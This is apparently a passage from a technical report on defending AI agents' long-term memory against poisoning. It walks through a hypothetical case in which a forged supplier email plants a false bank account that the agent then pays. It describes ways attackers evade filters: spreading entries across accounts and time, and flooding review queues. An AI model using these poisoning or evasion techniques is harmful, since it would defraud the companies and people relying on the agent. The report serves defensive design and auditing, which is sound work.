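Deshmukh and Das say in their abstract that the whole defence stays within this limit, but their slides report a false positive rate above 0.10 in 23 of 48 test set-ups, with an average of 0.096 across all 48. This is probably because the limit covers only the judge. The metadata check runs first and has a false alarm rate of about 5% by design, so a safe limit for the two together would be nearer 0.13. Each set-up also had only 30 clean batches, so a single false alarm changes its rate by more than three percentage points. Even for the judge alone, the limit is an average over many possible calibrations, and it stops applying if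 the company's traffic changes.

A false-alarm rate of 9.6% is too high for a human queue. If the invented company's agents make 10,000 retrievals a day, reviewers would have to check 960 harmless batches, which would take 32 hours at two minutes each. MemShield makes more sense as an automatic screen, which is how Deshmukh and Das designed it. It caught 99% of coordinated attacks on average, compared with 38% for the judge alone, and called the judge about a third as often.

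Recall fell to 73% when attackers wrote from different accounts, and to 47% when they also spread the entries over time and varied the context tags. The method does not cover a single poisoned entry because there is nothing to compare it with. Any method that groups entries by source has the same limit, since an attacker can evade it by using more sources or sending fewer entries.

### Sampling, expiry and asking at the time of use

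Reading a random sample of the queue helps a reviewer estimate how often the filter is wrong, but is likely to miss real attacks. If the reviewer reads 20 of the 204 held entries each day, the sample has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the four real attacks. From the same 20 entries, though, the reviewer can tell fairly quickly whether the filter is flagging harmless text. Bhowmik needed only 50 to show that nearly all the retrieval filter's drops were groundless. Sampling accepted entries can also reveal plain false statements, but slowly. With 1 poisoned entry in 10,000, a daily sample of 100 would find one about every hundred days, if the reviewer recognised it.

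Expiry clears the backlog without anyone having to decide on each entry. If reviewers get through 120 of 200 entries a day, the other 80 eventually expire. Bhowmik's results suggest that losing most of them would do no noticeable harm. But expiry treats an entry that nobody reviewed like a rejected one, and the loss can be permanent. In Microsoft's email quarantine, for example, nobody can recover a message after it expires. A memory system could lessen the harm by keeping expired entries where a reviewer can find them but the agent can't.

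The company could also wait until the agent needs a held entry and ask the user then. Many entries would never come up, so nobody would have to review them, and the user would see the entry together with the task it affects.

Bhowmik's filter, though, withheld memories from 14.9% of questions, so asking the user for approval each time would interrupt about one question in seven, nearly always without cause. Users would soon develop the habits that Anthropic observed. The software could save each answer and not ask again about the same memory. This would remove more than half of the interruptions, since the filter dropped each distrusted memory 2.4 times on average, but it would also turn one hurried click into a lasting approval, which Louck's single-use approvals are meant to prevent.

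Standing permissions also tend to accumulate. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about 5 points every five weeks. Most of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes the same tendency in security software, where people add exceptions to silence false alarms and the exceptions build up and persist. The equivalent in a memory queue is a button to always accept entries from a certain sender. Each such exception shortens the queue, but it also lets anyone who takes over that sender's account add entries without review. Setting an expiry date on these exceptions would be safer than setting one on the held entries.

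### Flooding the queue

An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose, which the figures so far don't include. Filters react to known phrases, so anyone can write harmless messages that trip them. If an attacker sent the invented company 2,000 emails asking the assistant to remember some trivial fact, reviewing them would take an extra 66 hours and 40 minutes, and the attacker could send the forged bank notice among them. The share of real attacks in the queue would fall from 2% to about 0.2%. Reviewers would reach the notice after hundreds of dull decisions, and by that stage Anthropic's testers were refusing only one dangerous command in twenty.

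A flood weakens some of the remedies more than others. A random sample of 20 now has less than a 1% chance of including the forged notice. Under an expiry rule, the flood can push genuine entries past their deadline, so the attacker can make the agent forget genuine information as well as believe false information. Asking at the time of use is less affected, because the trivial entries cause no questions until the agent retrieves them. AWS's alarm on the rejection rate should also go off, but it doesn't clear the queue.

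Limiting how many entries each sender can have in the queue would stop a flood from one account but not from 2,000 accounts. Grouping entries by what they would change may work better. Uetz and colleagues group alerts by the computer or user they affect, which the attacker can't multiply as easily as sending addresses. Similarly, 2,000 messages about one supplier's bank details could form a single case, which the bookkeeper could check with one phone call. A company with 300 suppliers would then never have more than 300 such cases open, and the trivial facts about everything else could wait or expire.

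## Records needed to explain and undo a past decision: tracing one poisoned memory

Filters and tired reviewers will let some false entries through. When someone discovers one of them weeks later, the company has to find out how the entry got in, what the agent did with it and what needs correcting. It can do so only if the software kept the right records from the start.

The following hypothetical incident continues the case of the paper supplier. The company scores new entries with AM-Sentry's checklist, and a person decides on every entry with a final score between 0.3 and 0.5.

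| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 January | The agent stores the supplier's account as ending in 4417 (entry M-0118) |
| 3 June | The forged email arrives and a reviewer releases it. The agent stores 9082 (M-2041) and marks M-0118 as out of date |
| 5 June | A weekly summary (M-2077) repeats the new number |
| 18 June | The agent retrieves M-2041 and pays €6,200 to 9082 |
| 2 July | The agent retrieves M-2077, but not M-2041, and pays €4,850 to 9082 |
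| 3 July | The agent saves the July payment as a worked example (M-2190) |
| 13 July | The supplier phones to ask why two invoices are unpaid |

The false entry was 40 days old when the supplier phoned, and the company had sent €11,050 to a thief.

### From the payment back to the reviewer

The investigator starts with the record of the July payment, which identifies the retrieval that came before it. The retrieval record lists the entries that the software placed in the context. Of those, only the weekly summary contains 9082. The summary's lineage lists 20 sources, including M-2041, which leads to the email and the reviewer's decision.

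The investigator's questions determine what the log must contain. This is the record that the software wrote when it admitted M-2041:

| Question | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| What arrived? | Original text | The full email, with its headers |
| Where did it come from? | Source, channel, time | An outside address resembling the supplier's; email; 3 June, 09:12 |
| What did the agent store? | Entry ID, stored text | M-2041; "The paper supplier's account ends in 9082" |
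| Why did the software hold it? | Score and its inputs | 0.39; vulnerability 0.6, sensitivity 0.0, source trust 0.3, contradiction 0.5, instruction 1.0, verifiability 0.5, justification 1.0 |
| Which rules applied? | Policy version | Version 14: hold scores from 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Which model gave the ratings? | Model version, prompt version, full reply | The judge's exact version and its unedited reply |
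| Who released it, and why? | Reviewer, time, reason, evidence | Reviewer 7; 3 June, 11:40; "known supplier"; no evidence |
| What did the reviewer see? | Displayed material | The email and the score, but not M-0118 |
| How does it relate to other entries? | Lineage | Derived from the email; replaced M-0118 |

The total of 0.39 explains why the software held the email. From the separate ratings, the investigator can also see that the judge was too lenient about vulnerability, and can search for other entries that it misrated in the same way.

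The versions matter because the company may have changed its rules or its model since June. Applying July's thresholds to the email could produce a plausible but wrong explanation of the June decision.

One field records what the reviewer saw. The investigator can see from it that the queue never displayed the old account number, so the company also needs to fix the display. A designer could easily leave this field out, and the investigator would then probably blame Reviewer 7 for carelessness.

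Adding later events to this record would alter it, so the software writes a new record for each retrieval and each action. A retrieval record holds the time, the request, and the rank, score, trust label and exact text of every entry returned. An action record holds the tool, the values the agent passed to it, the preceding retrieval, any approval and the result. For the July payment, the values are account 9082 and €4,850, and the result is the bank's reference number.

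### What the agent knew on 2 July

Each fact needs two sets of dates, one for when it holds in the world and one for when the system had it on record. Database designers call this bitemporal storage. The forged email claimed that the new account applied from 1 June, but the agent learned of it only on 3 June. On 13 July the company learned that 4417 had been correct all along, and the software recorded this as a new entry.

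| Entry | Account | Holds from | On record from | On record until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-0118 | 4417 | 12 January | 12 January | 3 June |
| M-2041 | 9082 | 1 June | 3 June | 13 July |
| M-2303 | 4417 | 12 January | 13 July | – |

To find what the agent had on record on day *d*, the investigator selects the entries for which

on record from ≤ *d* < on record until

For 2 July, this gives M-2041 and the number 9082. To find what the company now believes was true on 2 July, she selects the entries on record today that hold for that date. This gives M-2303 and the number 4417.

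If the software had kept only the dates on which each fact holds, and had corrected them in July, the log would show 4417 throughout and the agent would seem to have invented 9082. If it had kept only the recording dates, it could start using a new account too early. For example, if the supplier announces on 20 July that it will change banks on 1 August, an invoice paid on 25 July should still go to the old account, but the software could send it to the new one.

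### What existing logs record

The log in Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' clinical-records study covers part of this schema. For each decision, it records the question, the trust score, the result of each check, the written reasons, and whether the software stored or rejected the entry. But the log couldn't account for every attack, because the memory layer never made a decision on most of the poison queries in the GPT-4o-mini run. An identifier that stays with each request through every layer would show where the request stopped.

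Bhowmik also checked that the log was complete. A logging program tagged every model call with its purpose and step. An automatic check then confirmed that each call had reached the intended model, that every turn of the conversation had gone through extraction, and that each defence had given exactly one verdict on every item. All 135 runs passed, two of them with a known exception. A company could check every night that each new memory has exactly one admission record, to find any gap within a day rather than during an investigation.

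In the Aegis experiments, Karunanidhi recorded the identifier of every planted entry when writing it, which made it possible to restore the poisoned test memory to its exact clean state. The restoration was simple because the software didn't summarise the false entries and Karunanidhi already knew which they were, whereas a company has to find them first.

AWS offers several of the necessary records, but customers have to assemble them. According to AWS's *Memory record streaming*, AgentCore can send a notification whenever it creates, updates or deletes a memory record. AWS also provides traces that link events to the memories they create or access, which would cover much of the lineage and retrieval history. To get these traces, customers have to add monitoring code to the agent.

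Tool calls are harder to reconstruct. AgentCore Gateway, the service that connects agents to tools, doesn't log individual requests by default, and turning on this logging costs extra, as AWS's *Enable CloudTrail data event logging for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway resources* explains. Even with logging on, AWS removes the contents of requests and responses, according to its *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events*. The log could show that the agent called the payment tool on 2 July but not which account it paid, so the payment software has to record the account.

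The original email could also disappear too soon, because AWS lets customers choose when short-term events expire. With a 30-day limit and no other copy, the email would have been gone ten days before the supplier phoned. AWS also recommends alarms for attempts to read another user's memory area and for frequent writes by one agent, but a single forged email would not set off either one.

### Finding the cause by replay

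If the retrieval records are missing, an investigator can rerun the harmful task without one memory at a time and see whether the harm disappears. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, calculate

influence of a memory = harm in the original run − harm in the rerun without it

where harm is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it didn't. They combine this with a second score, which is higher for memories that contradict similar ones, and delete the memories that rank highest.

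In tests against MINJA attacks with GPT-4o, deleting the suspect memories cut attack success from 70% to 0% on exam questions and from 83.3% to 0% on a shopping site. Neither score was enough on its own. With the replay score alone, 32% of attacks still worked on the exam questions and 48% on the shopping site.

The zeros depend on how the two scores are weighted. Tan and colleagues gave the replay score a weight of 0.6. At 0.4 or 0.8, between 19% and 40% of attacks still worked across the three models they tested. An operator who has no known attacks for tuning the weight should expect weaker protection.

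The method also fails abruptly as the share of poisoned memories rises. On the exam questions, GPT-4o recovered fully when 20% of the memory was poisoned, but at 25% the attack still succeeded 60% of the time. Tan and colleagues explain that poisoned memories start to support one another, so removing one changes little. This could happen with only two copies of a claim. If the software had retrieved both M-2041 and the weekly summary before a payment, removing either would have left 9082 in the context, so neither would have looked like the cause.

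Replay also takes a lot of work. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that testing *K* retrieved memories this way requires *K* complete reruns, including the agent's actions. *AttnTrace* (2025) instead uses a model's attention weights to estimate which texts in the context led to its output. Its tests include a healthcare agent that retrieved 50 texts from a memory containing three malicious ones. This method can narrow the search, but it still requires knowing which texts were in the context.

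A rerun may also differ from the original even if the investigator has all the inputs. Bhowmik set the temperature to zero, which should remove deliberate randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next word fragment. Yet undefended runs of the same conversation differed by up to 21 stored memories and 3 percentage points in accuracy. Bhowmik also used a hosted model without a fixed version, so its provider could change it between runs.

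A rerun in July may therefore extract a different sentence from the June email even if the log is correct, and a rerun that pays 9082 doesn't prove that the agent did so for the same reason the first time. Besides the inputs, the log has to contain the outputs: the judge's ratings, the extracted sentence, the list of retrieved entries and the payment request. In tests of the write screen, Karunanidhi similarly saved each model reply under the system, the model and a hash of the prompt. (A hash is a short code computed from a text that changes if the text does.) Later runs could then use the saved reply instead of calling the model again.

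Reruns are still useful as an experiment. If the agent pays 9082 in 18 of 20 reruns with the weekly summary and in none without it, the summary almost certainly influences the choice. These results are evidence of how the agent tends to behave, but the investigator needs the log to establish what it did on 2 July.

### Following the entry forward

Once the investigator has found M-2041, she has to list everything it affected. Yang and colleagues track two processes in their benchmark, persistence and propagation. Persistence means the original poisoned entry stays in memory and the agent can still retrieve it, as happened on 18 June. Propagation means later sessions copy the poison into new entries or rewrite harmless ones to include it, as happened with the weekly summary and the worked example. They compare copies of the memory from different times and use an LLM judge to identify the poison.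 A company with incomplete lineage could do the same if it has kept old copies.

Deleting M-2041 wouldn't remove 9082 from the summary or the worked example. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems, including Mem0, A-MEM and Zep, for this kind of problem. They deleted or corrected source items, or changed the interface of a tool that stored procedures relied on. Afterwards, 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items were still available to the agent, and over 92% of later actions used invalid information.

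The forward trace depends on nearly complete lineage. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, their repair method left 17.7% of the affected items in use. With 5% missing, it left 61.8%, presumably because one missing link can hide everything further down the chain. If the summary had no link to M-2041, the investigator would miss both the summary and the worked example derived from it. So even if a system ignores weak sources when it assigns trust labels, its log should list them.

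The trace also has to include retrievals that didn't lead to a payment. Suppose a colleague asked the agent for the supplier's account number in June and copied 9082 into a spreadsheet. The log would show the question and the answer but not the spreadsheet, so somebody would have to ask the colleague what they did with the number.

### Undoing the damage

Zhao and colleagues' method first withdraws the false entry and everything derived from it, so that the agent can't use any of it during the repair. It then rebuilds the derived entries from the remaining sources, tests them, and restores those that pass. If the lineage records are complete, no invalid item stays in use, because the method is designed to withdraw them all.

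This is safe, but the agent loses a lot of memory. After deletions, the method restored 22.4% of the items it considered repairable in a tool-use benchmark and 5.1% in a long-term memory benchmark. Attempting every possible repair restored only slightly more, 24.6% and 5.5%. The method restored more after corrections, 45.1% and 33.1%, because the software had a replacement for the bad source. The company can make a correction, since it knows that the right number is 4417.

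*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a less drastic method. The software builds a graph that connects memories to claims, plans, tool calls and answers, then follows it forward from each known faulty memory. It keeps anything that also has support from an unaffected source and reruns only the steps needed for a correct final answer. On 150 constructed cases with GPT-4o, this method produced the right answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model chose what to repair. It also kept every harmless memory.

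When Wang and colleagues gave the last request to a fresh agent with the repaired memory, 26.6% of the repaired cases failed again. The failure rate was 12.1% when a language model chose the repair. Rerunning nearly every step cut it to 7.1% but took an average of 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7, which for a payment agent still costs far less than another misdirected invoice.

The test for independent support is also lenient, because one unaffected source is enough to keep an entry. The weekly summary has 19 unaffected sources, so it would stay in memory with 9082 still in it. In the experiment, the test kept 141 of the 143 derived memories it examined, and the software quarantined none. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method cleans up summaries. The investigator should also search the whole memory for "9082", although this would miss an entry that mentions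 only "the supplier's new account".

She could instead remove everything that came from the same untrusted source. *memorywire* reports a test of seven recovery procedures on a memory with 30 poisoned entries. It scored each procedure as

recovery = (harmonic mean of poison removed and useful memory kept) × resistance to the poison's return

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so doing nothing and erasing everything both score zero. Removing entries by untrusted source did best, at 0.64. The detectors in OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored only 0.036 on these entries, which were plausible false facts. In the company's case, the obvious source to remove is the forger's address. Removing all outside email would wrongly remove the genuine supplier's too.

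After the repair, the company should repeat the two payment requests in a test environment with no connection to the bank. This checks whether the agent now chooses 4417, which a list of deleted entries can't establish.

None of these methods brings back the €11,050. Wang and colleagues say that rollback repairs only the agent's own records, so the company has to ask its bank to recall the transfers. Blocking a payment before it goes out is much better. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes MemTX, a system that holds new memories in a provisional state and blocks irreversible tool calls while any of them await confirmation. MemTX would have helped here only if confirmation required more than Reviewer 7's click.

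### Detecting changes to the log

An investigator needs to know that nobody has altered the log since June. A reviewer might want to edit it to hide a mistake, or a thief with access might do so to remove the evidence. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log either, because a hostile instruction could then cause it to.

AWS warns that AgentCore's history of outdated memories doesn't show whether someone has changed a record outside the normal process. To detect such changes, AWS recommends storing each record with an HMAC, a code computed from the record and a secret key. Software recomputes the code each time it reads the record, and if the two codes differ, the record has changed.

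An HMAC on each record doesn't reveal that someone has deleted a whole record along with its code. A hash chain does, because each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, record *n*)

If somebody changes or deletes record 500, its hash and all the later ones no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could still recalculate every hash or cut off the most recent records, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to a place that the log's administrators can't change.

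Even an unaltered log can be dangerous to read, because it contains the full forged email. If the company uses an agent to search the log, that agent shouldn't be able to make payments or write to memory.

### Keeping records and erasing them

Keeping every record would help an investigator, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long the company may keep personal data. Article 17 also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. A limited company's bank account details usually aren't personal data, but the name of its contact person is.

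Suppose the forged email used the name of Anna, a real employee of the supplier, and she asks the company to erase her data. Article 17 exempts data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or to pursue or defend legal claims. The company can probably keep this email while it tries to recover the money. It would be much harder to justify keeping every email indefinitely in case one turns out to be forged.

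The company can reduce the conflict by storing each text separately from the decision record and encrypting it with its own key. Destroying the key makes the text unreadable but leaves the score, the dates and the hash chain intact. The hash should also depend on a secret that the company can destroy. Otherwise somebody could guess a short text, such as a name, and confirm the guess by hashing it. These steps may not satisfy every erasure request, because the remaining details may still identify a person.

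Erasing data requires the same lineage records as repairing memory. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, deleting a source left between 69.8% and 89.6% of the affected items in use. If the company deletes only Anna's email, her details could survive in summaries.

By contrast, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For most of these systems, the Act doesn't specify fields like those in the admission record. Companies that supply or use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

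According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that only pays suppliers probably falls into neither group, but one that also sorts job applications is probably high-risk.

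The company should keep each admission record for as long as the entry, or anything derived from it, remains in use, and for some time afterwards. Six months would have been long enough for this investigation, but an agent can keep a memory for years. If it first acts on a false memory after eight months, the company may have deleted the record of who admitted it. If the record contains personal data, the company needs a reason under the GDPR to keep it that long.
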